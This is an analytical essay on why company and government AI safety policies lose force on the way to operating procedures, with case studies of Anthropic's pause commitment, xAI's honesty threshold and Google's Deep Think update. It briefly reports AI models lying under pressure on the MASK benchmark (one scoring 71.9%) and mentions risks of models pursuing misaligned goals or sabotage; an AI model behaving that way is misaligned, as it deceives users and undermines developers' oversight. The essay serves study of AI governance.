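# How AI safety policies lose binding force on the way to operating procedures

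## What makes a policy binding, and the steps from promise to procedure

AI safety policies set out how companies and governments will test AI systems, sort them by risk and hold back the dangerous ones. AI companies began publishing them for their most capable models in 2023, and governments issue their own for the systems that public agencies use. Many contain a sentence like this invented one: "We will not release a model whose risks are unacceptable." Whether that sentence changes anything depends on what happens when an employee has to apply it.

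Suppose a launch manager has a new version of a chatbot ready three days after a competitor released a similar product. To obey the sentence, she would need to know whether a new version of an old model counts as "a model", whether a preview for fifty customers counts as a "release", which risks to look at, how much risk is too much, and who can stop the launch. The sentence gives her none of this, and she cannot look up the missing standard elsewhere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research non-profit that works on the safety of advanced models, states in a footnote that there is "no consensus or clear framework" for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. The manager lacks an operating procedure, which is an instruction that tells staff what to do, when, who does it and what record to keep.

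### Obligation, precision and delegation

Binding force is the degree to which a written commitment limits what an organisation can do when following it puts the organisation at a disadvantage. A promise to run tests that the company would have run anyway therefore has no binding force. In the AI industry, much of the disadvantage comes from competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to do the same.

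Binding force can be usefully measured on the three scales that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) applied to international agreements in *The Concept of Legalization*: obligation, precision and delegation. An agreement can be high on one and low on another. Companies making promises resemble states making treaties in one respect, which is that usually no authority above them can force them to perform.

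Obligation concerns whether a commitment binds the actor, in the sense that others can judge its behaviour under the rules and procedures of law. The scale starts with unconditional duties. Below them come duties with escape clauses (provisions that let a party lower or suspend its own commitment), then mere exhortation, and finally texts that expressly deny any intent to be legally bound. The invented promise is worded like an unconditional duty, since "will not" admits no exceptions, but it ranks near the bottom because a company wrote it about itself and can rewrite it. Abbott and colleagues describe the same mismatch in declarations of the UN General Assembly, which lay down firm-sounding norms although the Assembly has no formal legislative power. Companies often rewrite their policies; METR's index *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September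 2023. A revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, but the obligation is weak in either case because the company chooses what to change.

Who judges whether an escape clause applies matters as much as whether the clause exists. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights in an emergency, but a court supervises their use of that power. The standard withdrawal clause in arms control treaties is much softer because it lets a state leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

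Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, both the aim and the means. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a precise rule. "Do not drive recklessly" is what lawyers call a standard, which gets a definite meaning only when someone applies it to a case. "Unacceptable" is a standard at best. It may be worse, because the promise doesn't specify to whom the risk must be unacceptable. If it means unacceptable to the company, then a company accepts the risk by releasing a model, and no release could break the promise. That puts the promise at the lowest level of the precision scale, where nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

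A vaguely worded rule can still be strong. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and courts have built up increasingly precise precedent on what that means. Vague norms are a bigger problem where there is no such court, because the actors they were meant to govern usually interpret them. A vague rule can also be stricter than a precise one. Drivers who normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Similarly, a cautious company might hold back more models under the word "unacceptable" than under a numerical threshold set too high.

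Delegation means giving third parties the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Courts whose decisions bind the parties are at the top of this scale, with arbitration and mediation below them and plain bargaining at the bottom. The invented promise mentions no third party. The concept has to be loosened to fit a company, because the launch manager will turn first to a colleague, and an internal safety committee is not a third party in the original sense. But the committee can serve some of the same function if it holds a decision right, meaning a recognised authority to approve, refuse, waive or stop, and the launch team cannot overrule it. It serves much less of that function if it can only advise.

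The promise therefore scores low on all three if judged by its status rather than its grammar. That places it in the bottom row of Abbott and colleagues' classification, with the Group of 7 and the balance of power.

A low score alone is not a reason to condemn a policy. The same article does not claim that harder commitments are better, and Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states and firms often prefer softer ones. Soft commitments can also harden. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general in its language, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. The chance to harden a policy later is probably the best argument for loose AI policies, since the science of measuring AI risk is young and a precise rule written today may target the wrong thing. But this argument supports starting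 with a soft policy, and it weakens the longer the policy stays soft.

### Frameworks, system cards and the Seoul commitments

Promises of this kind appear mainly in company safety frameworks and government AI directives. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical building block of these frameworks as an "if-then commitment". For example, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological weapons, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. A government AI directive is an instruction from a central body to the agencies under it on how they may assess and use AI systems. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for instance, requires federal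 departments to assess a system's likely impact before they put it into service. A directive is more binding at the outset than a company's pledge because the body that issues it has authority over the agencies that must follow it.

A system card is the report that a company publishes with a particular model, giving test results and safeguards. It describes what the company did, whereas the framework states in advance what the company will do. Outsiders who want to know whether a company kept to its framework often have little to go on besides these two documents, both written by the company.

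Safety frameworks spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On its opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a common set of commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also specifies what a framework should contain. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, and must explain how they chose them. They must describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and assign roles and resources for doing it. In the extreme, they commit "not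 to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last clause is close to the invented promise, and the provisions around it make it more precise. One line requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The commitments gain little on the other two scales. They are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk stays below them, and no outside body rules on a breach. The closest parallel among international agreements is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was moderately precise, expressly non-binding, and delegated little authority to anyone. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK Government's announcement, but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

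Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the survey. By March 2025, just after the French summit, METR counted twelve companies with policies, and the timing suggests that the deadline was a large part of the reason for the increase. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, but in November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework. Two of the eight are partial cases. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Seoul text attaches no penalty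 to missing the deadline, but legislators have since begun to add legal obligations. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### The seven steps

The three scales describe a rule and the institutions around it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that it would still be possible to ask whether harder rules produce more compliance. So a commitment can score well and still never reach the launch manager. Seven steps lie between the published promise and a consequence for breaking it, and each has to produce something the next can use.

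| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The launch manager's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A public intention | A sentence that fixes who must do what, and under which condition | "Unacceptable" leaves the condition open |
| Coverage | The sentence and a description of the new system | A yes or no: does this system trigger the procedure? | Nobody knows whether a new version counts |
| Risk tier | Test results and thresholds | A class that determines which safeguards the system needs | There are no thresholds to compare results with |
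| Decision | The tier, the evidence and the remaining risk | A recorded approval, refusal, waiver or stop | No one holds the right to refuse |
| Working safeguard | The decision and its conditions | A control that operates in the live system, such as a filter or an access limit | Engineers have nothing to build |
| Check | Records, and the control itself | A finding, by someone other than the people who did the work, on whether the earlier steps happened | There are no records to examine |
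| Penalty | A finding of breach | A cost to the organisation, or a forced correction | There is no finding, so no cost |

When a policy loses force at an early step, the later steps lose it too. If someone decides that a new chatbot is a minor update outside the policy, nobody runs the tests or assigns a tier, and a checker later has no decision to examine. Losses at coverage, the step that determines whether the policy applies, are therefore harder to notice than an executive overruling a committee, which at least leaves the committee's refusal in the minutes.

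The steps are less orderly in practice than in the table. Bengio and colleagues describe how frameworks commonly require one evaluation of a model before the company adds safeguards and a second analysis, of the remaining risk, afterwards. A team may repeat the middle steps several times before anyone approves a release.

Precision matters most in the wording, the coverage and the risk tier. Delegation concerns who decides and who checks, and obligation is clearest in the penalty. None of the three covers whether the safeguard works. A law can require a filter and an inspector can ask to see it, but an engineer still has to build one that catches dangerous requests.

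### Decoupling

An organisation can have all seven steps on paper and carry out few of them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard account of how this happens. It argues that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the right departments and policies brings legitimacy and resources. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and strict enforcement would create a record of every case they don't fit. So organisations keep the formal rules, let daily practice follow practical needs, and inspect lightly. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of rules from practice "decoupling".

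They expected it most where outputs are hard to appraise, such as in schools, research and development units and government bureaucracies. AI safety work falls under the last two. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company assessed a model's risks well than for a buyer to tell whether a car starts. According to Bengio and colleagues, there are no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks yet.

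A decoupled organisation runs on trust, whereas one acting in bad faith publishes promises it doesn't intend to keep or hides known breaches. Suppose the launch manager fills in the safety review form, and the reviewer signs it because she knows the manager to be careful. Each assumes that somebody in the testing team has looked at the biology results. The file is complete, the model goes out on time, and nobody has lied. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence such rituals produce is "in no way fraudulent", since people who share it also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They also explain that inspections tend to become ceremonial because a real inspection implies that a colleague may be incompetent or dishonest, which lowers morale. Threatening to punish liars does little to prevent this kind of failure, but giving a named person the duty to read the biology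 results would do more.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, distinguishes "ethics washing" from genuine ethical action by the failure to turn principles into regular practice, rather than by motive. This test suits outsiders better, since they can sometimes document such a failure but can rarely prove an intention. They still need evidence of practice, however, and a weak policy document doesn't provide it. A company with few public commitments may have strong internal governance, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions, and the reverse also happens.

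In a second form of decoupling, staff follow the policy faithfully but it fails to serve its purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* calls this a gap between means and ends and argues that it has become more common and more consequential than the first form. The paper lists its usual results as increasingly complex internal structures, permanent reform, and resources drawn away from the organisation's core goals. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applies both forms to technology companies. In the launch manager's company, the second form would mean that the testers run every evaluation on schedule and file every record, but the evaluations miss the dangerous ability. The testers would pass a check that covered only whether staff followed the procedure.

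## How the wording of a commitment limits what can be enforced

An outsider can show that a company broke a commitment only if the wording rules something out. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), contains both sentences that rule something out and sentences that don't, sometimes on the same page. The first four rows below come from it, and the phrases in the last row are common across the industry.

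| Wording | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Six months pass without a report |
| "We will make a significant effort to meet or exceed" a competitor's standard | The company hardly tried, which only insiders could show |
| "We will strive to avoid" lowering goals merely because they proved too hard | Almost nothing, since an attempt is enough |
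| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Nothing, because a forecast can be wrong but nobody can break it |
| "May consider", "as appropriate" | Nothing, because acting and not acting both comply |

Three of these contain "will", which readers tend to take as a firm promise. Only the first is firm in practice, because an act and a date follow the verb.

Some commitments give a company two ways to comply. Anthropic's Risk Reports are periodic public assessments of the dangers its models pose. When a report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Engineers could therefore remove the safeguard a week later without breaching the commitment, as long as a later report mentioned the removal. Anthropic adds that it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes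 from significantly raising the risk. An outsider can check whether the company disclosed a change, but has little basis for challenging the change itself.

Undefined adjectives such as "severe" and "acceptable" leave the same gap as "unacceptable" did in the launch manager's case. Older industries usually close this gap with a risk tolerance, the largest risk an organisation will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. An invented example is "less than a one in a million chance per year that our model contributes to an event killing a thousand people". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, scored all twelve companies it covered below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A company that states no tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts, but outsiders find it hard to scrutinise.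 Stating the tolerance also makes any later weakening visible.

Nobody can measure a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so SaferAI's researchers propose using two measurable proxies. One tracks the risk, such as a model's score on a biology test, and the other tracks the safeguards, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. If the risk measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own, or the company pauses. This makes the rule testable, but the modelling needed to show that these thresholds keep the risk within the tolerance is still immature.

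Precise wording narrows disputes over a commitment without ending them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and violations of them. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about which models the threshold covered, not what the threshold was.

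In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body existed to settle the matter before the model shipped.

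When a commitment has an escape clause, outsiders have to find out whether the condition for the exception held, not just whether the company did what it promised. If that condition concerns a rival's unreleased models, hardly anyone outside the two companies can know. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which SaferAI's researchers warn could weaken standards collectively. For example, company A could relax a safeguard because company B lacks it, then B could relax another and point to A, and both would still have complied with their own frameworks.

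### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt to measure how much these documents commit companies to. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on every criterion and published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

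Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. That ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
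| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Companies can reasonably defend vague wording on risk analysis by saying that the science is young, since even the composite of everyone's best practices reaches only 39%. That defence is much weaker for governance, where the gap is widest. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, and a company doesn't need new science to write down who decides whether to pause.

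The peer ceiling probably overstates what is feasible. Scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve companies' scores 65 times favours generous scores. The companies' best practices might also be hard to combine in one organisation. Still, the 36-point gap between the median and the ceiling is unlikely to be all noise.

The larger limitation is that the researchers scored documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its text. They also note that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Readers therefore can't use the scores to rank companies by safety. The scores are better evidence of how much an outsider could hold each company to, since outsiders rely on the published text.

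### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise can weaken while its main sentence stays the same, as the history of one Anthropic commitment shows. The first edition of the company's safety policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of model capability and attached safeguards to each. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces what happened to that commitment and its exceptions.

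| Edition | Promise to pause | When Anthropic could relax its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Yes, if safeguards for the next level aren't ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Yes | If another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise, only delays that depend on competitors | No exception needed |
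| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a note that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit | No exception needed |

The first escape clause required something close to the end of the world. The second, introduced in 2024, required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is fairly common in a competitive industry. Anthropic did say that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But it did not mention the broader clause among "the most notable changes" in the policy's October 2024 changelog entry, where it also told readers that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

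Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept existing safeguards but dropped the company's future commitment to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. That level of security is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The policy separates such recommendations from what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and says of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

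Three things replaced the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, which Anthropic describes as public goals it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments". The Risk Reports must explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify going ahead, and they also cover some models it uses only internally. An appendix sets out competitor-contingent commitments, which take effect only if rivals are in a certain position.

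The July 2026 text contains three of these duties. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

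A company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is near. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies, so the policy's default matters more than its conditions. Williams and Freund note that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. As a result, the weaker safeguards now apply when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

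### Why Anthropic dropped the promise, and what critics replied

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stops while the others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, was blunter, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead" (quoted by Gallagher).

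The second reason is that if finding a dangerous capability obliges a company to stop, its testers have a reason not to find it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

Williams and Freund initially viewed the rewrite negatively but became more favourable. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add transparency. They prefer the third option, and they value the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed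 in such a structured way.

Williams and Freund still have many concerns, however. The pause commitment had meant that releasing an inadequately protected model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a Risk Report that admits unacceptable risk while justifying deployment won't cause the same alarm. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may weaken their commitments too, without adopting the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact. It also had choices beyond the three options. Williams and Freund suggest unconditional promises that would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

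They also observe that actually pausing would have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted others to act. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar point about China, arguing that pausing AI research soon would show seriousness before negotiations on an international slowdown. If that is right, the collective action argument is incomplete, because it treats other developers' behaviour as fixed.

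Gallagher reads the episode as confirming Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate commitments that cut into returns. On this view, Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and the remedy is minimum standards written by someone other than the companies. Gallagher and Anthropic agree surprisingly closely about the cause, but they differ on whether a company should keep its promise until such standards exist. Gallagher is also less forgiving of the separate, thinner document Anthropic wrote to comply with California law.

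### Whether an honest weak promise constrains more

If the honesty argument is right, a company should admit dangerous capabilities more readily once the admission no longer forces it to stop. The record loosely fits this prediction. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

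Nine months later, under the new policy, Anthropic declared that a threshold for automated research had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in a 10 November filing with the US securities regulator. The threshold concerns AI contributions doubling the pace of AI progress, and the company based its declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

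This is weak evidence for the honesty argument, because a lot else had changed. The threshold was different, the models were more capable, and a company selling shares faces legal liability for what it leaves out of a prospectus. Liability may well have mattered most, since Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

It is also unclear what the declaration obliged the company to do. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include logging all critical development work and ambitious research on security. But the competitor-contingent duties apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold. A system card dated the day before the filing placed Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, below it. Anthropic had therefore met the threshold but may not have had a model that crossed it. The first of those duties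 also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", and the filing doesn't specify which future models it refers to or when they will arrive. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model, which he might extend if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Anthropic proposes for legislation.

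None of these steps followed from a promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as voluntary and unilateral, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own.

The delay is evidence about Anthropic's intentions but very little evidence about its policy, so it should not be counted as a success for honest weak promises. No written commitment required the delay, and Amodei could have cancelled it in December without breaking any sentence in the policy. It is also unclear whether the delay put the company at any disadvantage. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release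 of its next AI model*, places the announcement amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

Under the old promise, Anthropic built its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests, access controls and tighter security. Karnofsky stresses how much effort they took, and version 3.0 counts this kind of pressure as a past success of the policy. But Karnofsky says nobody can currently meet the standard for the highest level of security. The promise thus seems to have constrained the company where compliance was difficult but possible. It had little force where staff thought compliance impossible or ruinous, so being honest about those cases loses less than it appears to. This favours removing the impossible requirements and keeping the hard ones, but it is not clear that version 3.0 drew the line in the right place.

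Weak promises can still be useful if they are precise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the outside participants in its paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded itself, and missing the goal would have embarrassed the company but not blocked a launch. Still, the goal has a deadline and a measurable standard, unlike a commitment to keep risk at "acceptable levels". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also promises in its October Roadmap to produce a policy framework on the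 pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

### Who may amend a framework

A company that can rewrite its policy at will can avoid a breach by changing the text first. Rules on amendment, often called change control, determine how hard that is and whether anyone notices. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

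These rules place decisions about changes above the launch team, which makes quiet edits harder. But they don't require advance notice, so the public may learn of a change on the day it takes effect. They also don't require the Trust's consent, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments as one of the three main gaps in current law.

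Amendments are hard to judge, as an episode from 2024 shows. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In a review of its own compliance, the company found that it had finished one round three days late, and it disclosed this and several other lapses. The new edition extended the interval to six months. Critics of Gallagher's kind will see a company that missed a deadline and then moved it. Anthropic explained that the short interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing well, which is plausible, and that the delay had given them time to improve the tests. Both the finding and the argument were possible only because the rule set a precise interval.

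Outsiders can weigh such an explanation only if the company gives one. SaferAI's researchers found that some frameworks had weakened without clear justification, and warned that without change logs observers can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat. Anthropic does explain small revisions in its change log. The July 2026 entry covers five changes, including one under which Anthropic shares fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Another narrows the automated research threshold so that it is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy.

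The changelog gives the least detail about version 3.0, the biggest revision. Its two-sentence entry calls the version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for 3.0. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason in the new text.

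Anthropic issued five editions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. But anyone who wants to show that a decision broke the policy must establish which edition was in force that day and whether it still contained the sentence they rely on.

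## Which models and updates a company's policy covers

Most duties in a safety framework begin only after a trigger, such as the first release of a new model, a material update to an old one, or a set date. METR lists the timing and frequency of testing among the common elements of company policies. The trigger can determine whether a model is tested at all. For example, if the policy covers only new models, a launch manager can release a chatbot untested by calling it an update.

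### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set the 50% limit on lying that the company's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, exceeded with a score of 71.9%. The MASK test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt pressures it to lie. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but it named a test, a number and a consequence.

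xAI had clearly deployed the model, since xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as available through partner companies and xAI's own interface for business customers.

Gallagher sums up xAI's justification as a claim that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. The model card is vaguer and never mentions the threshold. In it, xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, and that the results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". Yet xAI also acknowledged in the card that people can use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on its main model, Grok 4.

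The explanation also addresses the wrong risk. xAI adopted the MASK limit to guard against loss of control over AI systems, not to protect chat users from false answers. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater concern with a coding agent, which can edit files and execute code. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same objection. In xAI's defence, the 71.9% result may not describe how the model behaves in its usual job, because xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as a coding agent. But xAI didn't report a result with that software.

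xAI had a better argument available. Its framework allowed that, for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. The example it gave was a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI might release to trusted defenders. Relying on this clause would at least have meant admitting that the model had missed the limit.

The choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of model, as it does with Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its AI model catalogue, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model passes or fails depending on which mode counts as the "system", and xAI's framework did not specify one. Although the threshold was a precise number, xAI was therefore free to choose which models and modes it applied to.

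xAI did not settle that when it revised the document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, repeated the limit word for word and added no exemption for coding models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer contains it. A companion rule, that models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, has gone too. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. It still makes evaluation a precondition for public release and promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but it publishes no figure for "acceptable". A model with Grok Code Fast 1's score would break no stated limit under this text.

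### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think concerned how large an update has to be to require a new risk assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promised an assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google would judge from its own tests whether a later version met that standard.

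Deep Think is a mode that spends extra computation on hard problems. Google updated it on 12 February 2026. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had already assessed, had scored 31.1%. Google published no safety results with the update.

When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a follow-up, Google added that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of that model, the updated Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google corrected its first statement. Google then said that the gain in capability did not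 technically trigger the framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them.

That position is hard to reconcile with the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, so the new underlying model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the updated Deep Think. A gain that large seems to be "a material increase in performance". Google had also documented an earlier version of the mode separately, in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. That version raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 21.6% to 34.8%.

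The update was probably not dangerous by Google's own measures. According to the review, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several alert thresholds, the early-warning levels Google sets below its danger thresholds, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached all of them. Google may also have complied with its framework, because the trigger sentence commits it to doing an assessment, not to publishing it. But Google denied that the framework required the tests, which means it could skip them next time.

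Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. When he wrote, people still believed that only the mode had changed, not the underlying model. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computation a user spends on each question, and that anyone willing to build the right software around existing models could already outperform Deep Think. He therefore thought companies should test new models at high spending, such as $1,000 a question. If they did, a mode like Deep Think would probably make little difference to safety and wouldn't need its own assessment.

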